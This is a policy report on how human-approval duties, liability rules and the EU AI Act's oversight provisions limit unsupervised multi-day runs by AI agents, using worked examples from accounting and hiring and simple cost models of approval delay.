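# Liability and human-oversight rules for AI agents, and how far they limit unsupervised multi-day runs

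## What human oversight of an AI agent means, and what would limit long runs

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over many steps. It can open files, write and run programs, send messages and spend money, and it can keep working for hours or days on a single instruction, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

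Laws, regulators, courts, insurers and employers all impose some form of human oversight on AI agents. Some rules require a person to approve an action before it happens, some require that a person be able to step in, and some only settle who pays when things go wrong. Only a duty to approve necessarily makes an agent stop and wait. This difference matters most for long runs. A run is one stretch of agent work on a task, from its start until it finishes or stops. An unsupervised multi-day run lasts more than a day, and no person approves or watches the individual steps. If agents can work this way, the practical question is how far the rules will keep companies from letting them.

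Suppose a finance manager asks an agent on Monday morning to reconcile her company's accounts, which means checking that the ledger agrees with the bank statements and invoices and resolving any mismatches. The agent reads the files and writes code that pairs thousands of bank entries with invoices. One leftover entry can't be resolved without a missing credit note, so the agent emails the supplier on Monday evening and works on other entries until the reply comes on Tuesday afternoon. Early on Wednesday it pays the supplier the balance. Companies already split this kind of work among agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists finance agents that calculate accruals (costs incurred but not yet billed), match invoices between parts of a company and propose fixes for inconsistent entries at the end of an accounting period.

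### Where a person could stand

At one extreme, the manager approves every file the agent opens, every program it runs, the email and the payment. This makes her a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before it takes effect. The run advances only while she is at her desk, so when she goes home at six on Monday, the agent waits until nine on Tuesday. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. That seems a little strong, since some agents do ask for permission again and again. But Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one prompt after another until they no longer pay close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, adds to the problem.

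The manager could instead approve only the payment. This makes the payment a gated action, which the agent may not take without sign-off (a person's recorded approval of a proposed action or a finished result). Everything before it goes ahead without her. If the agent gets to the payment at two in the morning, it waits seven hours, but the company loses very little because nothing else depends on that step. One badly placed gate can delay a job more than several well-placed ones. If the company had gated the email to the supplier, the question would have gone out on Tuesday morning instead of Monday evening, and the reply, and perhaps the whole job, could have slipped by a day.

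In practice, people seem to require human approval for actions that are hard to undo. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of agent loops, which are written specifications for how an agent repeats its work and decides when to stop. Human approval appears in 36 percent of them, mostly where an action is destructive, financial, external or touches a live system. By that pattern, the email and the payment would each need approval, but the reading and coding would not. Because the collection contains specifications rather than logs, it is a poor guide to how often agents actually stop.

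If the agent instead pays the supplier by itself while the manager watches a dashboard with a stop button, she is a human on the loop, meaning a person who monitors the agent as it acts and can stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the clearest way to tell the two positions apart: an approval requirement is a gate, and a chance to veto is a switch. If the manager does nothing, the payment doesn't happen when her approval is required, but it goes through when she only has a veto.

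The test is useful because people use the words loosely. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) describes the Act as requiring a human in the loop, as do many others. But according to Baum and Laux, Article 14 of the Act calls for a switch. That article requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems in listed high-risk uses such as hiring. Baum and Laux add that a person who clicks "approve" on everything without reading it is in the loop but oversees nothing.

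A rule that a person must be able to stop an agent still allows unsupervised multi-day runs if it only requires that the agent raise an alert and that someone on call can halt it. This adds almost no cost. If the rule requires someone to watch live, the agent can still run without pausing, but the run is no longer unsupervised and the company needs staff on shift each night of the run.

The effect of reviewing the result depends on when the review happens. If the agent prepares the reconciled ledger and a payment order, but nothing leaves the company until the manager signs off on Wednesday, her review is still a gate at the very end of the run. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, "however routine". If she reads the log on Friday, after the money has gone, her review can improve next quarter's run but not this one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes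 a related position, the human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Such a person can cover many agents but sees individual harm late. The manager can also set limits beforehand, for instance by letting the agent pay only suppliers already on the books and only up to a fixed sum. Baum and Laux think such limits may remain workable for agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow.

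Last, the manager might do none of this, and the company might only be liable for the outcome. If the agent pays a fraudster, the company bears the loss, but the agent never has to wait for anyone's approval. The risk of loss may well lead the company to add an approval gate, but that would be its own choice, and it could choose insurance or a better agent instead.

### Where the requirements come from

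General law is binding and applies across industries. The main examples are the EU AI Act, data protection law and the AI laws of some US states.

Sector rules cover a particular field, such as banking or medicine. They include both binding regulations and guidance from supervisors. The guidance is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it is taking a risk.

Liability law determines who pays for harm. Under negligence, a company pays if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Both are binding, but neither by itself specifies how a finance manager should supervise an agent.

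A company's policy binds its staff and, through contracts, its suppliers and customers. Management can change its internal rules whenever it likes, but it can't change a statute.

There is also a lot of non-binding guidance. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as ways to secure oversight. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring these guidelines.

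### When a rule is what limits the run

A rule limits demand for long runs regardless of capability if buyers would want the run, the agent could do it, and the rule alone stops it or cuts it short. The test is whether the run would change if the rule were removed. Suppose a company's policy requires a manager to sign off on payments. The policy limits the run if she would otherwise let the agent pay at two in the morning, but not if she would check the payment anyway. The size of the limit also matters. An approval step that adds seven hours to the end of a three-day job is a real but small limit.

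The definition makes sense only if what people let an agent do can vary separately from what it is able to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that it can. They show how a developer could build one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request, at five levels of autonomy named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The payment gate makes the finance manager an approver. If she had only activity logs and an emergency off-switch, she would be an observer, even though the agent's skill would be the same.

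*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) includes a clear example of a limit set by law. In a defence surveillance project described in its interviews, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which excludes on-the-loop use "regardless of technical capability". In the other interviews, the source of the limit is less clear. Nearly everyone described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move people on to the loop later. One interviewee from the energy industry spoke of building up confidence and then being able to "incrementally release the human". The limit there seems to be trust, which can grow without any change in the law.

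By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so limits on long unsupervised runs already matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) said the best model succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 12 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models manage tasks of about a human work week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Everyday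 work is messier, and agents inside OpenAI finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80 percent success, task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those agents manage in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times longer than at Google.

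The first rival explanation for short runs is that agents are unreliable, and in accounting it is a serious one. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, gave nine leading models 160 tasks written by accounting and bookkeeping experts, including reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best model met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria on average. No model completed more than 2.6 percent of the tasks correctly on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5 percent on at least one of the eight. Those results date from July, and newer models have come out since. But in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two of the newest, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. On this evidence, a sensible finance manager would check the agent's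 books even if no rule required it. So the rule is probably not yet what limits the run for the accounts job as a whole, but it could quickly become the limit if agents improve at anything like the pace METR measures.

Habit can produce the same pattern. A manager who has always checked the reconciliation at five o'clock may keep doing so when an agent does the work.

Many tasks are also small. A company with forty invoices has no job that would take an agent three days. But people are handing over larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, reports growth in long tasks during the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, so it must have started at about a tenth of users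 or less. An agent may need far less time than a person, though. If it can finish a week of human work in an afternoon, nobody needs a multi-day run, with or without rules. The accounts run takes three days partly because the supplier takes most of a day to answer an email.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can show the direction of a rule's effect, and why requiring approval for the supplier email is more burdensome than requiring it for the payment. Estimating the size of the effect takes data from other sources. Legal texts set out what the finance manager must do, but not whether she does it or would have done it anyway. Court rulings show who paid in disputes that reached judgment, but they come years late and don't cover cases that were settled.

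Surveys are the most direct way to learn why companies keep a person in the loop. But people report reasons that sound good, so they may cite compliance when the real reason is that they don't yet trust the agent.

Usage records, by contrast, show what people did but rarely why an agent stopped. They often report turn duration, the time an agent works between one human input and its next stop. If the accounts agent halts on Wednesday morning, the log looks the same whether the cause was a regulation, a cautious manager or a software fault. Most of these records also come from the companies that sell the agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every metric in the Codex study is OpenAI's own.

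Researchers can test whether approval does any good by planting a false invoice among real ones and counting how many reviewers let it through. A poor result would weaken the case for requiring approval, but the rule would still interrupt runs just as much, and legislators do not always repeal rules that work badly.

Precedents from older automation are the most direct evidence of how oversight rules might limit long runs. In some cases the machines already worked well, so we can see what regulators still required when capability was no longer the issue. The comparison is weak, however, because most of those machines did one narrow job, while an agent can write its own code and email strangers.

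## Theory: how approval duties and liability change the value of a long run

An approval rule leaves the agent idle until someone answers, and it takes up that person's time. A small model, with illustrative dollar amounts and hours, shows when each of these effects matters.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a run contains T hours of work and n gated actions, and the agent waits w hours for an answer on each one. If the agent can do nothing else while waiting, the run takes T + nw hours. With 60 hours of work, six gated actions and four-hour waits, the run takes 84 hours, 29 percent of which the agent spends waiting. The longest unattended stretch of work also shrinks, from 60 hours to about ten if the gates are evenly spaced.

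The wait at each gate is a steady four hours only if someone answers at night. Suppose instead that the reviewer works nine to five on weekdays, the run starts at nine on Monday, and a gate follows every ten hours of work. The agent reaches each gate at seven in the evening and waits until the next working morning. The same 60 hours of work then takes eight days.

Faster agents spend a larger share of the run waiting, because speed reduces the working time T but not the waiting time nw. An agent that did the 60 hours of work in six would still wait 24 hours, which would then be 80 percent of the run.

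The reviewer's own time matters most when there are many gates. Approving 2,000 commands at 30 seconds each takes nearly 17 hours. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) has a formula for this kind of cost, which sets a higher price for a decision sent to a person than for one the agent makes alone. If each decision costs one cent for the agent and 50 cents for the person (30 seconds at $60 an hour), gating all 2,000 commands costs $1,000, while gating only six costs about $23.

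Companies can shrink the delay without dropping the requirement, as these variations on the 60-hour run show.

| Arrangement | Hours waiting | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate approvals, four hours each | 24 | 84 |
| The same six approvals in two batches | 8 | 68 |
| Advance authorisation for four of the six | 8 | 68 |
| Three hours of other work during each wait | 6 | 66 |

An agent can batch approval requests only if it can put off the first actions until the others are ready. To keep working while it waits for approval, it needs tasks that don't depend on the held action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that traces which planned actions depend on one another, so that the agent can hold one action and carry on with those that don't need it.

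*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes authorising actions in advance through a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that a person has approved by rule. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. More serious actions require more confidence that they fall inside. This could remove most of the waiting, but only if the law accepts approval of a class of actions. If a statute requires a person to approve each payment, the agent must still wait for each approval.

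The wait for approval can also grow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not expand just because agents produce more work. In the simplest queueing model, with requests arriving at random, a reviewer who averages ten minutes per request completes each one an average of 20 minutes after it arrives if she is busy half the time, and 100 minutes after if she is busy 90 percent of the time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a budget that limits an agent's autonomy, alongside money and risk. If a company has one reviewer and many agents, the queue may limit its runs more than any single approval gate does.

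Whether delay reduces demand depends on what the run is worth. If each hour of delay costs $50 and each review costs $10, six approval gates with four-hour waits cost $1,260. A company would accept the interruptions for a run worth $5,000 but give up a run worth $1,000.

Some work is so hard to check that mandatory review would eliminate demand for agents to do it. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts extracting fields from documents, where checking is easy and a tool is worth using even if people review everything, with work that relies on judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. An agent saves an expert very little effort if the expert must work out every conclusion again.

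### When a company would choose sign-off anyway

Companies also ask for sign-off because it prevents losses. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, s the share of the loss that the company bears, and L the size of the loss. A review that costs c is worth having if

c < p · d · s · L.

This resembles the Learned Hand test, which American courts often use to decide whether someone was negligent. Under that test, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the test to human oversight of AI. The company's own calculation includes s because the company has little financial reason to prevent losses that fall on others.

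Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors, the company bears the whole loss, and a mistake costs $100,000. Reviewing an action saves the company $500 on average if the agent errs once in a hundred actions, and $5 if it errs once in ten thousand. A $10 review costs more than it saves once the error rate drops below 0.02 percent. If the review also delays the run by four hours, and each hour costs $50, that threshold rises to 0.42 percent.

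Companies are likely to require human sign-off less often as agents improve, but they must keep any sign-off the law requires until the law changes. The legal duty therefore starts to limit runs only once agents are good enough that companies would otherwise let them proceed without it.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) reaches a similar result for the timing of reviews. In its model, an agent can safely run longer between reviews when the agent is better, the workflow is simpler or the required quality is lower. A rule that fixed the interval would not account for any of these factors.

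*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the sign-off rule in a slightly different form. If the machine reads a field correctly with probability q, and a reviewed field is still wrong with probability r, review is worthwhile only when q < 1 − r − c/L. This form accounts for mistakes that reviewers introduce. If 0.5 percent of reviewed fields are wrong but only 0.1 percent of unreviewed ones are, review does harm even when it is free.

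The reviewer's skill can therefore matter as much as the agent's. *READY or Not* (2026) raised the assumed success rate of human review in its model of agent deployment from 80 to 85 percent, with no other changes. The number of qualifying setups rose from 318 to 472 out of 496, and the average share of cases sent to a person fell from 76 to 65 percent.

Voluntary review may also stop abruptly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds that when checking takes a lot of effort, a small change in conditions can switch a worker from one way of working to another. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer in 540 separate sessions. The reviewer's instructions said that a lookup took three minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so checking everything saved time once the error rate passed 4.5 percent. In almost every review, it checked either everything or nothing,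 and the switch came near that error rate. But the reviewer was working from figures in its instructions, and a human manager with an old habit of checking would probably be slower to stop.

### Why the fading could stall, or go too far

The inequality treats errors as independent, but an agent that misreads one invoice format may misread a thousand invoices. Suppose a fault strikes one batch in ten thousand and makes all thousand payments in that batch wrong, at a loss of $100,000 each. The faulty batch loses $100 million, so checking one payment per batch, with a 50 percent chance of noticing the fault, is worth $5,000 on average. Checking the other 999 adds much less per payment. Correlated errors are therefore a good reason to keep one approval per batch, but they add little to the case for approving every payment.

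Shared errors weaken the case for replacing a human reviewer with a second AI. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one task, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. An AI checker is cheap, but it may be least likely to catch the errors it shares with the agent it reviews.

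Sign-off also remains worthwhile when errors are rare but catastrophic. If an agent errs 0.01 percent of the time and reviewers catch half of those errors, reviewing an action that could cost $50 million is worth $2,500. Companies also tend to give better agents bigger jobs. If the stakes rise a hundredfold while the error rate falls a hundredfold, the value of review doesn't change.

Very low error rates are hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that an agent errs less than once in ten thousand runs, a company needs about 30,000 runs without an error, assuming the runs are independent. Few companies will have done that many multi-day runs of one kind on one version of a model. Many may keep the approval gate because they can't yet show that removing it is safe.

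Other pressures lead companies to drop review too early. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. For such a company, the review that was worth $500 is worth only $150. Insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the company is and price the policy accordingly. Otherwise, cover may reduce the company's care further.

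Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that sign-off could fade even if agents do not become reliable. The cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of checking it depends on human time. As the gap widens, they expect companies to find it privately rational to deploy unverified work, because they keep the gains while others share the risk. In terms of the inequality, c is too high and s too low. If voluntary sign-off disappeared, it would therefore be weak evidence that agents had become safe.

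The fading argument holds best for frequent, moderate and independent losses that fall on a company able to pay for them. When losses are large or correlated, companies have their own reasons to keep a few approval gates. In either case, a careful company has little reason to approve thousands of routine steps.

### How negligence and strict liability differ

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares strict liability and negligence in a simple model, where a company spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x) and the harm is h. Under strict liability, the company minimises x + p(x)h, as society would want. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of care at the level that minimises this sum, the company chooses that level too, because it then escapes liability.

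Negligence and strict liability create different incentives when courts can't see part of the care a person takes. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. Courts can't include such behaviour in the negligence standard, so drivers do too little of it, whereas under strict liability they still benefit from doing it. With AI agents, a court can see a log entry that records an approval, but it will find it much harder to tell whether the person read what she approved.

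In a simple example, a company can pay $8 for a reviewer to sign off on an action that has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and the reviewer catches half of all errors. Under strict liability, the sign-off reduces the company's expected damages by only $5, so the company skips it. If courts instead apply negligence and treat a recorded sign-off as sufficient care, the company expects to pay $10 in damages without the sign-off and none with it, so it keeps the sign-off. The reviewer's catch rate no longer affects the decision, because a reviewer who never caught an error would provide the same legal protection.

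A court that applied the Learned Hand test correctly would not require this sign-off, because it costs $8 and prevents only $5 of harm. But applying the test correctly takes good information about error rates and reviewers. Htin worries that courts will instead infer from the accident that someone must have been careless. If companies expect that, they have a reason to keep approval gates even after the gates cost more than the harm they prevent. That reason weakens as agents improve, since expected liability falls with the error rate, but it could last for years.

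Strict liability can make a company start fewer long runs, but it doesn't stop any halfway. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may use the agent too much. Under strict liability it pays for them, which raises the cost of each run. But if the company is short of assets, Shavell's earlier model shows that negligence can keep it careful when strict liability no longer would, because under negligence a fixed amount of care removes the entire liability.

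*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict or product liability fits best when an AI system works like a bounded tool and a defect causes the harm. When a person and an AI system have shared planning over a longer period, the paper wants courts to examine how they worked together, including whether conditions allowed the person to exercise meaningful judgement. Under that test, an approval given without reading what was being approved would count for less.

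Economists have also modelled the reviewer's effort directly. In Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), a negligence rule generally produces the best outcome when courts can use it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) assumes that courts can't use such a rule, because nobody observes how hard the user thinks. In this model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an algorithm, and a user decides how much effort to put into judging its advice. She stops when the burden of a little more effort would outweigh the reduction in her expected liability. Her effort therefore rises with her share of the liability and falls as the algorithm becomes more accurate.

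If the person using the algorithm judges its accuracy correctly, making her fully liable gives the best result. If she overestimates it, she makes too little effort even under full liability, and shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can help. But she then bears less of the loss, so she also has less reason to check. The model covers only algorithms that advise, so it applies better to a person approving an agent's actions than to an agent acting alone. It also suggests that the catch rate, d, falls along with the error rate. If so, the value of sign-off falls faster than the simple inequality implies.

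### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the backup pumps. Their mistake made the accident worse, but managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the designers hadn't given the operators the information they needed. Early news coverage focused on human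 error.

A person who approves an AI's actions can end up in the same position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty retrieval or memory software that caused the error is not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer required by the EU AI Act could become a "liability sponge" and that other safeguards could weaken as oversight intensifies.

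This gives a company another reason to keep sign-off even when it catches few errors. If an approval moves blame to an employee or a client's staff, it lowers the company's share of the loss. The saving may be small, because employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes and few employees could cover a large loss, but moving the blame can still protect managers and reputations. However, an approver who expects to be blamed if a three-day run goes wrong may insist on reading all of it or refuse to sign, which makes the wait longer.

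### When courts and markets shape each other

The discussion so far has taken the law as given. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, models a case in which the law depends on what the market does. He asks how a client can tell that a provider of AI-assisted services keeps people who are really able to override the AI. The client can't see this from the finished work, but a provider can promise to pay a large sum if the work fails. That promise would be too expensive for a provider that had let its experts go.

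The provider must pledge enough to make up for failures that the client can't prove. If the client can prove only half the failures, a $100,000 contract needs a $200,000 pledge, twice the loss. The provider must also have the capital or insurance to pay it, and courts must be willing to enforce a sum above the actual loss.

Bauer makes three main assumptions about enforcement. First, providers write the largest pledge the law could allow, and a court enforces it in full if it recognises maintaining human capability as a legitimate interest, but otherwise awards only compensation. Second, the court recognises that interest only when the multiple of the loss that the market expects courts to enforce is large enough for such pledges to distinguish capable providers. Third, the multiple needed for this varies between cases but is always more than one.

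Call the expected multiple m, and let F(m) be the share of cases in which a pledge works at that multiple. If λ is the most that courts would add to plain compensation, the next expected multiple is

D(m) = 1 + λF(m).

A fixed point is an expectation that reproduces itself. Plain compensation, m = 1, is always a fixed point, because no pledge works at that level and courts see nothing to protect. When λ is large enough, there is also a higher fixed point, with a tipping point between the two. In Bauer's calibration for England, λ is 3, the higher fixed point is 4 and the tipping point is 1.77. If the expected multiple is 3, the formula returns about 3.9 and expectations rise towards 4, but if it is 1.5, the formula returns 1.03 and they fall back to 1. Bauer finds only the low fixed point for the United States and Austria.

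The most important result for policy is that a loss of insurance cover can also change what courts recognise, because pledges stop working when providers can't pay them. In the English calibration, if the capital behind a pledge drops from five times the contract's value to 1.5 times, expectations fall below the tipping point within three periods. If the cover returns after one period, the market recovers. Once expectations have fallen below the tipping point, restoring the cover does not bring back the old multiple unless a random shock or an authoritative legal statement lifts expectations above that point again.

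A computer has checked the central arguments about fixed points and irreversibility, so the weak part is the legal premise. Bauer knows of no court that has ruled on whether maintaining human capability counts as a legitimate interest, and says a single ruling against it would reduce the model to the American case. He calibrated the numbers rather than estimating them from data, and under other reasonable assumptions the tipping point ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2. Providers might also avoid the problem by drafting their contracts differently.

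The model leaves out approval delay and the length of runs. Its penalties are damages that a provider and a client agree on in a contract, so it doesn't cover regulators' fines or harm to strangers. It also doesn't apply where a mechanical test can settle whether the work is right, as with some software. Oversight in the model means the ability to override, which an expert on call can provide while the agent keeps working. If pledges collapsed, providers would have less reason to keep such experts. Some clients might then stop buying work they couldn't trust, while others might accept it unsupervised, so even the direction of the effect on long runs is unclear.

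## General laws: the EU AI Act, data protection law and US state rules

If companies drop approval gates as agents improve, the gates that remain will mostly be those the law requires. People often cite Article 14 of the EU AI Act as such a requirement. Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk uses that Article 14 covers, including hiring and credit scoring. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops or markets a system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

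Suppose a company in Lyon gives an agent 3,000 job applications on a Friday evening. Over the weekend, the agent reads them, looks up the candidates' published work and ranks everyone. On Sunday night it sends 2,900 rejections and 100 interview invitations. Nobody watches the agent or approves any of its steps before the recruiters return on Monday.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. If a high-risk agent ran all weekend, reading its log on Monday, with no way to step in sooner, would probably not be enough. Because this is a design duty, people must be able to oversee the agent while it works, but Article 14(1) does not itself require someone to watch it all weekend.

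Paragraph 2 defines the purpose as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. An unfair rejection is such a risk, but a duplicate payment to a supplier normally isn't, however expensive.

Under paragraph 3, the oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that works alone for a weekend therefore needs more oversight than a tool that scores one CV and waits. The paragraph doesn't specify the form of the extra oversight, which could be more alerts, tighter limits or more staff. The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

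Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

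None of these requires a person to approve anything. For the hiring run, a dashboard, alerts to an on-call recruiter and a working stop button would cover most of the list, and this kind of oversight is a switch in Baum and Laux's terms.

The power to override is the hardest item to reconcile with the weekend run. A recruiter can't disregard a rejection that went out on Sunday night. She can reverse it on Monday, as the text allows, but by then the candidate may have taken another job. If an action is hard to undo, the power to override it is little use unless someone has time to use it beforehand. A cautious provider might hold the letters until noon on Monday and then send them unless someone cancels, which keeps the veto and lets the company know the length of the delay in advance.

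The only real approval requirement in Article 14 is in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The cameras can run for weeks, but action on each match has to wait for both confirmations. If each person takes four hours on average, and their response times are independent and exponentially distributed, the later confirmation arrives after six hours on average. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which probably account for much of the technology's use.

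Paragraph 5 explicitly requires approval for one use, so it is hard to argue that the legislators meant paragraph 4 to imply the same requirement for all other uses.

### What the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell job applicants when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and does not specify the number of overseers or their hours of attendance.

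The duty to follow instructions gives the provider a lot of influence. If the instructions for the hiring agent require a recruiter to confirm each rejection, the company breaks Article 26 by letting the agent send rejections without that confirmation. The provider's instructions can therefore make an approval gate a legal duty, even though neither article mentions one for hiring. Providers who worry about being blamed have a reason to include such a requirement, but customers who want weekend runs give them a reason to leave it out.

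Deployers must also suspend a system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights. This duty can end a run, but it doesn't require regular pauses, and it depends on somebody noticing the problem. If the agent misreads foreign degrees on Saturday and raises no alert, the company may have no reason to suspend it until Monday.

Article 26 separately requires police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect to get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. The initial identification of a suspect from objective facts is exempt. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search immediately and delete the data. The authorisation covers a search rather than each step, so it is more like permission for a whole agent run.

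### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Some systems in Annex III areas are exempt from the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists the four grounds in Article 6(3). A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or prepares for a later assessment. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work.

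The European Commission reads these grounds narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or recommends an outcome in a particular case, cannot. An agent that spent the weekend converting 3,000 CVs to one format and removing duplicates could probably run without any Article 14 duties. The duties apply once it ranks the candidates, even if recruiters make the final choice.

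Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", though it can help to show that a task is only preparatory. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) also says there is no human-in-the-loop exemption. So a company can't avoid the high-risk duties by adding a human sign-off at the end of a run, which removes one legal reason for having it.

Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. If one agent extracts qualifications, another compares them with the job description and a third writes the shortlist, the draft treats all three as a single system because together they serve a high-risk purpose.

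The draft could also extend the high-risk rules to agents sold for general office work. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring both providers and deployers of chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk duties. A company can itself become a provider if it uses a general agent that was not high-risk to rank applicants.

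The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, and the final wording could be narrower.

### Which agent jobs the Act covers

This table sorts six common jobs by whether the high-risk duties would apply to an agent that a company uses only for that job.

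| Agent job | High-risk duties | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Uncovered | Annex III does not list software development |
| Accounts | Uncovered | Reconciling a company's books does not evaluate individuals |
| Hiring | Covered | The agent filters, ranks or evaluates applicants |
| Credit scoring | Covered for individuals | Scoring a company from business data falls outside |
| Customer service | Unclear | It depends on what the agent decides for the customer |
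| Infrastructure control | Unclear | It depends on the agent's safety role and on who operates the infrastructure |

Neither coding nor the accounts job from the start of the report is on the list. In one example, the Commission's draft treats an accounting firm's use of AI to detect money laundering as outside the law-enforcement category, because the firm acts on its own behalf. The accounts agent would be on the list if the company also asked it to rate its bookkeepers' performance, since evaluating workers is a listed use.

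Annex III covers a customer-service agent that sets the price of someone's life insurance or decides who receives public benefits, but probably not one that tracks parcels and issues refunds. The same product could do all of this for different customers.

For infrastructure, the agent must be a safety component, and a member state must have formally identified its operator as critical. For example, the draft counts software that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, but not software that only analyses traffic flow. The line is less clear for maintenance. The draft includes systems that detect a need for maintenance if neglecting it could directly lead to physical harm, but it excludes a tool that predicts maintenance for gas pipelines, because independent safety systems keep working. A reliable backup may therefore exempt an agent from duties that would otherwise apply.

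A job that Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't cover can still fall under sector rules, and the EU's Product Liability Directive can make a provider pay for harm from defective software.

### Duties that do not apply yet

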